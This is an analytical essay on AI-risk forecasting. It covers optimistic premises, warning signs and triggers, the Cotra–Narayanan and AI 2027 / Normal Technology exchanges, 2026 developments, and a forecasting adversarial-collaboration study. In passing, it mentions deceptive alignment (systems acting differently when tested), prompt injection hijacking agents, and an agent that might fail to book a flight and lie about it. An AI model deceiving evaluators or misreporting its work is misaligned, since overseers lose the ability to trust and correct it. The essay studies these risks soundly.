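# Warning signs and conditional policies for when an optimistic premise about AI risk fails

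## Why watch the premise behind a low risk estimate?

Estimates of the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, differ by orders of magnitude. Some people at the low end base their estimates mostly on one general belief about how the technology will develop, rather than on detailed objections to the particular dangers that worried researchers describe. For instance, they may believe that progress will be slow enough to leave time to deal with engineered pandemics, AI systems that resist correction, and any other dangers that arise.

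A belief of this kind is an optimistic premise, a claim that, if true, would rule out AI catastrophe by every route. Philosophers call it a defeater. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the case for existential risk to two steps: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step is wrong, and the paper sorts the ways this could happen into "survival stories". An online list, the *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, collects positions that are each supposed to refute the whole concern on their own.

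A low risk estimate based on an optimistic premise is only as reliable as that premise. Unlike a probability of extinction, a claim about the speed of progress or adoption leads to predictions about the next few years that people can check.

### Two views of where AI is going

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the slow view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and to stay under human control throughout. Before a new AI method can change the economy, companies have to build products with it, people have to start using them, and firms, laws and habits have to adapt. On this view, benefits and harms come from deployed systems, so society has many chances to intervene however fast AI research advances.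 They also oppose drastic measures against superintelligence because they think such measures would concentrate power and make ordinary harms worse. They present their forecast as the median outcome, give no probabilities and do not cover military AI.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is a dated scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is based on AI research automation, the use of AI to do the work of improving AI. A fictional company's algorithmic research becomes 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task. The writers later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level general AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They thought the events of 2027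 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group expected a loop of self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years. The two sides have also worked on a joint statement of what they agree on.

### Four premises and how each would fail

One premise behind a low risk estimate is that AI progress is slow. Some respondents to the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) held this view, and one answered that the current approach does not lead to general AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add sociological reasons, namely that AI researchers herd around popular ideas and that one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. If the premise were failing, measured abilities would keep climbing at a steady or rising rate where skeptics had expected a plateau, and AI would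 be doing a growing share of AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that impacts will be slow even if methods improve arbitrarily fast, so their own case does not rest on this premise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they tell readers not to change their minds over a single impressive or disappointing model. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of systems builds a better one.

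Gradual adoption matters more to Narayanan and Kapoor. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy, took decades for electricity. Productivity statistics showed little gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and work around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project replies that they are looking at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals, when the most aggressive, such as AI companies, government staff and the military, will set the pace. If the reply is right, the premise would fail first in a few organisations that use AI heavily for consequential work and check less and less of it. National averages might not change for some time.

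Even if adoption is gradual, that does not block every route to harm. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption. Against misuse they rely on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which makes the low risk estimate depend more on institutions.

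The belief that institutions adapt in time has historical support. Narayanan and Kapoor list American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and aviation, where competing firms skimped on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They also give a counterexample, social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow. If the premise were failing, regulatory lag (the time between a change in what AI can do and a binding rule that addresses it) would lengthen, or precautions supported by all sides would not be enacted. There is some evidence of the second sign. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming", and they report no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. Their assessment seems to deserve some weight because they make the optimistic case themselves.

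The remaining premise is that dangers appear first in small forms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system will have to perform reliably on minor decisions long before anyone lets it make consequential ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its operators would shut it down and redesign it. This argument is persuasive for clumsy systems but much less so for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under evaluation and harmfully once it has enough power. Such a system would pass the small tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, and they regard it as an engineering problem. Signs that the premise has failed would include systems that behave differently when they recognise a test, or a serious accident with no run of minor ones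 before it. Such a failure would also make other warning signs less reliable, because anyone waiting for small incidents would continue to see none.

The failures of the four premises are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities does not give a valid estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe requires all four to fail, and gives each a 5% chance of failing, would get about six in a million this way. But rapid AI research automation would leave institutions less time, and it could produce very capable systems before weaker ones had been in use long enough to go visibly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write in their guide that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly.

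### A worked example

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how the chance of a flawed argument affects a scientific risk estimate. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. One in a thousand is not a harsh guess for the chance of a flaw, since the paper cites a statistical model suggesting that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do.

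Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty about an extremely low probability is more likely to raise it than lower it, because almost any alternative figure is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and concludes that if between 1% and 10% of safety assessments like the collider's are mistaken, the possibility of a mistake accounts for most of the upper bound on the risk.

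The formula carries over to an optimistic premise:

total risk = (chance the premise fails × risk if it fails) + (chance it holds × risk if it holds)

In this invented example, the premise has a 5% chance of failing. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if the premise fails and 0.1% if it holds. The 0.1% allows for routes to catastrophe that the premise does not fully cover.

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.01095, or about 1.1%

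Someone who took the premise for granted would have estimated the risk at 0.1%. More than 90% of the total risk comes from the 5% chance that the premise fails.

Suppose someone observes a sign that is four times as likely if the premise is failing as if it is holding. The odds of failure rise fourfold, from 1:19 to 4:19, which raises the probability of failure from 5% to 17.4%.

0.174 × 0.20 + 0.826 × 0.001 ≈ 3.6%

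With a sign twenty times likelier under failure, the odds become 20 to 19 and the chance of failure 51.3%.

0.513 × 0.20 + 0.487 × 0.001 ≈ 10%

The ratio determines how much a sign moves the total, and even a dramatic event can have a ratio close to one. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, and found this strange because their thesis does not depend on whether capabilities stall. Repeated signs can also mislead. Two independent fourfold signs would take the total to about 9%, but two tests built from similar tasks are closer to one sign counted twice.

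The example also shows that people can agree about a sign and still disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks a failed premise would raise the risk only to 1%, rather than 20%, starts with a risk estimate of about 0.15%. Even after seeing a sign that is twenty times as likely if the premise has failed, their estimate stays below 0.6%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the inputs altogether. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because we have no reference class of similar past events and no precise model. They may well be right, but there is still reason to watch the premise. Their essay compares catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' or users' intent with disastrous results, to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements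 settled the question. If the risk from misalignment is of this kind, the right response is more observation.

### Indicators, triggers and alarms

A sign with a high ratio is still of little use if it comes too late. A leading indicator changes before the outcome it warns of, while a trailing indicator changes only after the outcome has begun. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), asked whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that Thompson accepted their account of slow effects on work because economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Those figures are decent evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but they would be a poor warning sign because they would change only once the transformation was under way.

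Unfortunately, early signs are usually ambiguous, and by the time a sign is conclusive, much of the time for responding has gone. How early a sign must come depends on the response. A month's notice may be enough for a company that has to restrict access to a model, but it is nearly useless to a legislature.

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts a planned response when it is met. AI companies' if-then commitments use triggers: they promise specific protections once a system has a specific capability. Setting the condition in advance matters because people reinterpret evidence as it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in the debate over how fast AI is diffusing, each side seems to grow more certain of its own reading as more data comes out.

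A trigger can give a false alarm, where its condition is met although the premise holds, or a missed alarm, where the premise fails but the condition is met too late to matter or not at all. Suppose the fourfold sign appears in 80% of cases where the premise is failing and 20% of cases where it holds. With the same 5% chance of failure, the alarm goes off in 23 of 100 cases, 4 times correctly and 19 times falsely, and misses one failure. If the sign appeared in only 4% of the cases where the premise holds, raising the ratio from four to twenty, there would be about 4 false alarms, and an alarm would be right about half the time. If the fourfold sign stays absent, the total risk falls from 1.1% to about 0.4%.

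Whether 19 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm each one does. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when the possible harm is very large, the bar for taking a warning seriously should be low. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 over the warnings of Roger Boisjoly and other engineers. All seven crew members died. The paper considers the objection that such a rule would prohibit almost anything, as long as somebody claimed it could cause a big enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, but this will not persuade anyone who thinks those probabilities are groundless. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for restrictions based on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, especially when the restrictions burden people who did not cause the harm. It seems reasonable to let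 the bar vary with the response, so that a weak sign is enough to justify closer measurement but stopping a product's release requires a strong one.

### Assumption-based planning

Planners outside AI have a method for this problem called assumption-based planning, which RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. Dewar and colleagues (1993) described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* as a tool for very uncertain times. James Dewar's later book of the same name sets out five steps. Planners list a plan's assumptions, then pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan's success depends heavily on them) and vulnerable to future events. For each of these, they name signposts, events or thresholds that show the assumption is broken or dangerously weak. They then choose shaping actions to help the assumption hold and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

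Dewar uses the example of planning dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, and a morning forecast of rain is a signpost. If the car has been unreliable, repairing it is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's is a hedge. Dewar finds that people think of shaping actions more easily than hedges.

In the case of AI, the optimistic premise is the load-bearing assumption, and a signpost becomes a trigger once someone attaches a response to it. If the premise is that institutions will adapt, improving the government's technical expertise would be a shaping action, and a law drafted now to take effect if they don't adapt would be a hedge. Narayanan and Kapoor propose part of this. They recommend early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protections however AI develops, and they ask policymakers to improve their readiness to change course if its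 trajectory changes, but they don't specify a condition that would trigger the change.

The evidence that the method works comes largely from its developers, and Dewar concedes that surprises that never happened are hard to count. In one partly successful case from the book, the planners told a manufacturing company in late 2000 that its plans appeared to assume an endless economic boom. The head of planning agreed that it would be prudent to think through a couple of downturns, but the market turned before the company had finished.

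## Which observations have skeptics and concerned researchers agreed would count?

A warning sign is most persuasive when skeptics have agreed in advance that it would count. Skeptics and worried researchers made two serious attempts to agree on such signs for AI in 2025. In April, *Asterisk* magazine published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation in which Ajeya Cotra spent much of the time asking Narayanan what would change his mind. Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worried that dangerous capabilities could emerge within a few years and with little warning. In November, three *AI 2027* authors and both *AI as Normal Technology* authors published a joint statement with predictions that can already be partly checked.

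### What would change Narayanan's mind

Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. For example, an agent that books travel has to learn to handle unusual cases, and in his view much of that learning has to happen on real tasks inside organisations. Collecting the data takes time, and customers may not tolerate the agent's mistakes.

Cotra asked what would follow if skills transferred from areas where training data are easy to get, such as games, code and simulations. Narayanan answered that significant transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or a truly convincing simulation, would count strongly against the speed limit. He said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world skill entirely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving a car, planning a wedding, or talking to a client and then drafting an effective legal complaint.

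Carry-over is hard to measure from outside a company. Cotra pointed out that a fair test needs tasks unlike those in the training data, and outsiders don't know what the training data contain. Narayanan suggested asking a model to learn an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook. Cotra had seen a paper that tried this, but found the result unsatisfying because the model fell short of fluency. Narayanan agreed that human-level fluency was the result to look for.

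Narayanan also uses a toy test in which he plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model, lets it go first, and wins every time. When he asked why he was so good at the game, he got answers about his skill at reading robot minds. The behaviour of OpenAI's models changed sharply between versions of GPT-4, and he assumed the company had fine-tuned them to be more aware of context. If he was right, a pass on a test like this may show only that the developer trained for it.

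Cotra then asked about an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell because it has to triple-check everything. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. This is probably the best leading indicator in the conversation, because a small team could build such an agent before any company could sell it, and before it had any effect on the economy. In April 2025, Narayanan had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable.

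Narayanan would also regard it as a big shift if a fairly general assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights without special setup, and worked well enough that he would want to use it. He listed obstacles that had held such products back, including unreliability, cost, and prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or email hijacks the agent. Overcoming all of them within a year or two, even for one application, would significantly change his evaluation.

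With a few weeks of 2026 left, the evidence suggests that no such assistant has arrived. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported on ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks from the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners. Agents received short requests in realistic workspaces containing emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets and receipts. Even agents running on the leading models left four in ten tasks incomplete on average. This isn't conclusive, because an assistant that finishes six tasks in ten might still be worth having where mistakes are easy to spot. Narayanan never gave a success rate, and only he can judge whether he would want to use the product.

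Cotra worried most that none of these products would give much warning. She suspected that AI companies might put most of their effort into speeding up AI research and not bother with a great personal assistant, which would be much easier to build afterwards. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment. But he agreed that it could be revealed if outsiders could see a company's internal productivity trials, usage logs and staff surveys. If these showed AI systems rapidly gaining authority across broad areas, reaching the level of a team lead, making procurement decisions and moving significant sums of money, he said that would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

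The cybersecurity observation has more to do with policy. If attackers were gaining on defenders as AI became more capable, Narayanan would conclude that society should consider slowing AI development at some level of capability. In April 2025 he saw no such shift in any domain. He would measure it with contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. As far as he knew, nobody had repeated it since it ended in 2016. A single contest can't show a trend, so someone would have to fund regular ones.

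### When a pause might be justified

Cotra pressed Narayanan hardest on biological weapons. She asked him to imagine a randomised trial showing that AI could talk ordinary high school students through making smallpox, including how to order DNA fragments and get past suppliers' identity checks. She then asked whether, in that case, he would support pausing AI development until those checks were stronger.

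Narayanan replied that testing should show such a result coming long before it arrived. Even then, with low confidence, he would rather screen the materials needed for synthesis and tighten identity checks, and he considered a pause one of the least effective remedies. Cotra asked him to suppose that they were unlucky and the first trial gave this result. Narayanan then said that some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence from the trial was compelling, open models (those anyone can download) were not competitive with the most advanced ones, and a pause would affect attackers' access.

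The condition about open models may be the hardest to satisfy. If attackers can download an equally capable model, stopping the leading companies achieves little. Cotra observed that people who get this result in 2027 might wish they had restricted open models in 2025, but she was torn because open models also let outsiders see what AI can do and do safety research. Narayanan saw some value in keeping that option but doubted that future risks justified restrictions at the time. He also warned that governments would lose legitimacy by intervening heavily against speculative harms. A government that declines to act early could therefore make the condition impossible to meet later, a problem that neither of them resolved.

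When Cotra asked why he expected plenty of warning, Narayanan said that progress would probably be continuous by default, and that good measurement could help make it so. If people gave up on continuity, he said, the case for intervention would have the same structure as a case for costly preparations because aliens might land tomorrow. He asked those who want intervention to propose an observable, continuous measure that relates to the real world rather than to abstract capability. He admitted he still had to work out what this would mean in practice.

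The demand seems reasonable for expensive or coercive policies, but it is harder to meet when a system conceals what it can do or when progress happens inside a company. Narayanan also conceded that if no early warning comes, the most likely reason is that too little of the right kind of measurement was done, so the absence of warnings is reassuring only where someone has been looking for them. He strongly supported Cotra's proposal for visibility into AI companies, which he described as a way to achieve continuity.

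The questions in this conversation went mostly in one direction. There is no comparable list of observations that would make Cotra less worried.

### The joint statement

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* has Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen as contributors from one camp and Narayanan and Kapoor from the other. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft, after a workshop where participants looked for strongly held near-term disagreements and were surprised to find none.

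Skeptics and concerned researchers agreed on one condition under which the optimistic view fails, which is that someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They defined strong AGI as, roughly, AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do on a computer, equally well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their normal-technology view would then have failed or no longer be useful, but they think it might still hold if strong AGI arrived more slowly.

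This is a real concession, but strong AGI would come too late to serve as a warning, because it is the outcome the worried side wants to prepare for. It may also be hard to recognise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recall their argument that people won't necessarily know whether AGI has been built, even after the fact. The two sides could easily disagree about whether the agreed condition had occurred.

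The statement also contains shared expectations for the next few years:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system could possibly outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website. It might sometimes get lost in the page, fail to book, and then lie about having done so.
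- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029 the world will probably still look basically as it did in 2025. People will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to independently discover new science.

The expectations about benchmarks and flights are claims about what is possible or would be unsurprising, so hardly any outcome could refute them. Both camps accepted all four expectations, so none was designed to separate them. Most of the disagreements they recorded will take much longer to settle. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

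### How the predictions fared in 2026

Within a year, results in mathematics cast serious doubt on the prediction about science. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described an attempt by the company's AI, Claude, to settle the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude failed, but improved a longstanding bound on how many of the relevant points obey the conjecture. That autumn OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, by finding a vortex in which the standard equations for a viscous fluid break down. The mathematician Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed such a breakdown existed.

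On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists it with other results from the same week, including separate proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory that Anthropic and OpenAI posted five hours apart.

Whether these results refute the prediction depends on the meaning of "science" and "independently", which the statement left undefined. "Science" may or may not include mathematics, and "independently" could mean that AI does the decisive work or that it also chooses what to work on. Alpöge says a human guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude moved far ahead near the end. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can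 ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

At least for mathematics, the prediction seems to have failed in substance, more than two years before its deadline. Ord's point is a good reason not to extend that conclusion to all of science. Someone could still defend the prediction by insisting that an independent discoverer must also pose the question, but few readers in 2025 would have guessed that its wording allowed for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

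The failed prediction is strong evidence against the premise that AI progress is slow, but much weaker evidence against gradual adoption. Narayanan had told Cotra that how much harm errors do explains much of where agents work and where they don't, and a wrong proof does little harm when a computer can check every step. The failure somewhat favours the *AI 2027* side, because its members had agreed "only barely" with the shared picture of 2029.

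The two sides also no longer share the forecast for strong AGI, because one side changed its mind. When the statement came out, the median dates of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were 2030, 2035 and 2033, all later than when *AI 2027* appeared. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved back towards earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, after faster progress in coding than they had expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026). They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to strong AGI, will arrive before 2028.

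The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Concerned researchers were surprised too. However, outsiders can't fully check the basis for this change, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

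The expectation that AI would keep failing at mundane tasks has held up so far. The ShellBench results show that agents could not reliably finish office errands, even though a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared the same autumn.

### The promised metrics

The Asterisk statement ended by announcing that its contributors were still working together on metrics to tell the two futures apart before either arrives. No jointly authored set seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Each side has instead developed its own measures.

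Narayanan and Kapoor had already planned to turn HAL, their leaderboard for AI agents, into an early warning system. It would identify when agents cross ability thresholds that are necessary, though not always sufficient, for transformative effects in a given field. In May 2026, they and 16 co-authors, none from the *AI 2027* team, published *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). The paper is part of CRUX, a project that tests agents on real-world tasks.

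In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two measures to its forecasting model: AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their software engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). It had found that its earlier measure, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, had "huge weaknesses" as a guide to when AI would automate coding.

Both choices are sensible, but each group has mostly built measures for the area where its own theory predicts the important events will happen. AI companies could speed up enormously while agents still struggled with ordinary websites, and each side could then cite its own measure as confirmation. To agree on a joint set of observations, the two groups would have had to decide in advance which measure should carry more weight in that case.

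### Who changed their minds

In September 2026, Anthropic published some of the inside information about an AI company that Cotra had wished for. It reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan replied in a note that month that the company's chart did not imply that an intelligence explosion or superintelligence was anywhere close. He argued that people were conflating different things, such as delegating a task, automating a whole process, and making faster progress.

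His main precedent was software, where AI already wrote nearly all the code for many teams. Those teams still needed engineers, and it was unclear how much software had improved for its users. He expected the same in research, with AI taking over whatever people could specify as a task and humans remaining essential for the work between those tasks. He also noted that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%.

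This does not contradict what Narayanan told Cotra. They had discussed broad deference across a company, including over purchasing and significant sums of money, while Anthropic's figure covers only research and development. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in about six months is at least a movement towards that condition, and neither of them had said how much deference, in how many areas, would be enough. Narayanan wrote his note before the METR assessment and the Riemann proof, so it doesn't show how he interprets either.

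In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR now employs her, but she did not work on the report or see the unredacted version.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is a more informative case because he had been arguing for longer timelines. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and would be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

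Mathematics was an important reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits the models' strengths even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that make training more efficient or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help a great deal in finding such methods.

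The step from mathematics to AI research is the weaker part of the argument. A computer can check a proof completely, but a new training method has to be tested in experiments, which use scarce computing power and can give misleading results at small scale. Patel also has direct evidence, including METR's report. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. His new forecast depends on AI becoming capable of AI research before other work, much as Cotra feared in 2025.

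The observations that Cotra and Narayanan discussed did not include progress in mathematics. It seems that people can agree on a careful list of signs and then be persuaded by something that isn't on it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that people should have made many of these updates months earlier, and asked whether they had really needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting about themselves. The complaint has some merit, but companies that sell AI have reasons to exaggerate its progress, so an outside assessment is worth more to a skeptic. Such assessments also take time. According to Patel, METR's team spent three months inside Anthropic.

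### Agreeing on evidence and agreeing on action

Narayanan and Cotra agreed that the hypothetical smallpox trial would reveal a grave danger. He would have responded first through suppliers and identity checks, but she was asking about AI development itself.

Other people who disagree about the evidence still want some of the same things done. Patel hosted a debate in late November, published as Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In it, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary.

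In the joint statement, both camps also want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. They want governments to build technical expertise and to watch for rapid AI progress made in secret, which they all consider potentially catastrophic. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

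None of these policies is conditional. They all apply immediately, whichever side is right, which makes them easier to agree on. The contributors named no observation that would oblige them to support stronger policies, and they attached no policy even to the agreed failure of the normal-technology view. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues were calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The statement does not commit Narayanan and Kapoor to a view on that proposal.

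Skeptics and concerned researchers may be closest to agreement on recursive self-improvement. Narayanan dismissed talk of an imminent explosion in his September note, but he also wrote that full self-improvement, with no human in the loop, could break the balance that keeps people in control. He called it arguably a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing power, superintelligence or harm. He also welcomed a statement from OpenAI that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. He did not specify which measurement would show that full self-improvement was about to begin.

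## How far did agreed test questions move forecasters?

Narayanan didn't attach probabilities to his list of observations, so we can't tell how much any of them would change his view. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran an experiment that did include probabilities. It asked 22 people with very different views of AI risk to work together, in what is called an adversarial collaboration, to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of a larger dispute. Nearly all the questions would have an answer by 2030.

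The experiment followed a 2022 forecasting tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent forecasting records) argued there for four months without either side materially changing the other's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of that suspicion with a smaller group and much more contact. An article on the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

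### Who took part and what they did

Eleven participants were skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

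Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each joined a video call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's views before proposing cruxes. This produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each.

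For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes, and then the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 if the answer was yes. The study counted extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, as an existential catastrophe. The organisers calculated each person's estimate of the risk if the answer was no, since the two conditional estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the person's overall estimate.

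### How far the estimates moved

The skeptics' median estimate of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these changes overstate the effect of the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said their reason was that the public and policymakers had started taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of those three made the largest change in the study, from 60% to 30%.

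Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One of the five who raised their estimates reasoned that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. That implied the forecast was already too low, so this skeptic multiplied it by ten and eventually finished at one in a million.

Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in such projects reported updating their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars can run a joint study to test their disagreement, while the forecasters had only each other's arguments and the news.

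### Two scores for a question

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. The first score, the value of information (VOI), measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Write U for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and C for a yes to the question:

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U | not C), P(U))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

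K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The base-10 logarithms make a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would in percentage points, which matters when half the participants' forecasts are near zero. The highest possible VOI comes from learning whether the catastrophe itself will happen, and the study mostly gives scores as a percentage of that maximum.

The second score, the value of discrimination (VOD), measures how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a), and

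VOD = D now − [w × D after a yes + (1 − w) × D after a no]

Here w is a compromise between their two estimates of the chance of a yes, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A negative score means the answer should increase their disagreement.

A question can do well on the first score and badly on the second. Suppose Ann puts the risk at 20% and Ben at 2%, and both give a question a 50% chance of a yes. A yes would move Ann to 35% and Ben to 3.5%, and a no would move Ann to 5% and Ben to 0.5%.

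Ann's VOI = 0.5 × 0.0264 + 0.5 × 0.0408 = 0.0336

That is 15% of her maximum, and Ben's score is nearly 7% of his. But the gap between them, now 18 percentage points, would become either 31.5 or 4.5, which averages 18 again. On the logarithmic measure it grows slightly:

VOD = 0.196 − (0.5 × 0.369 + 0.5 × 0.046) ≈ −0.012

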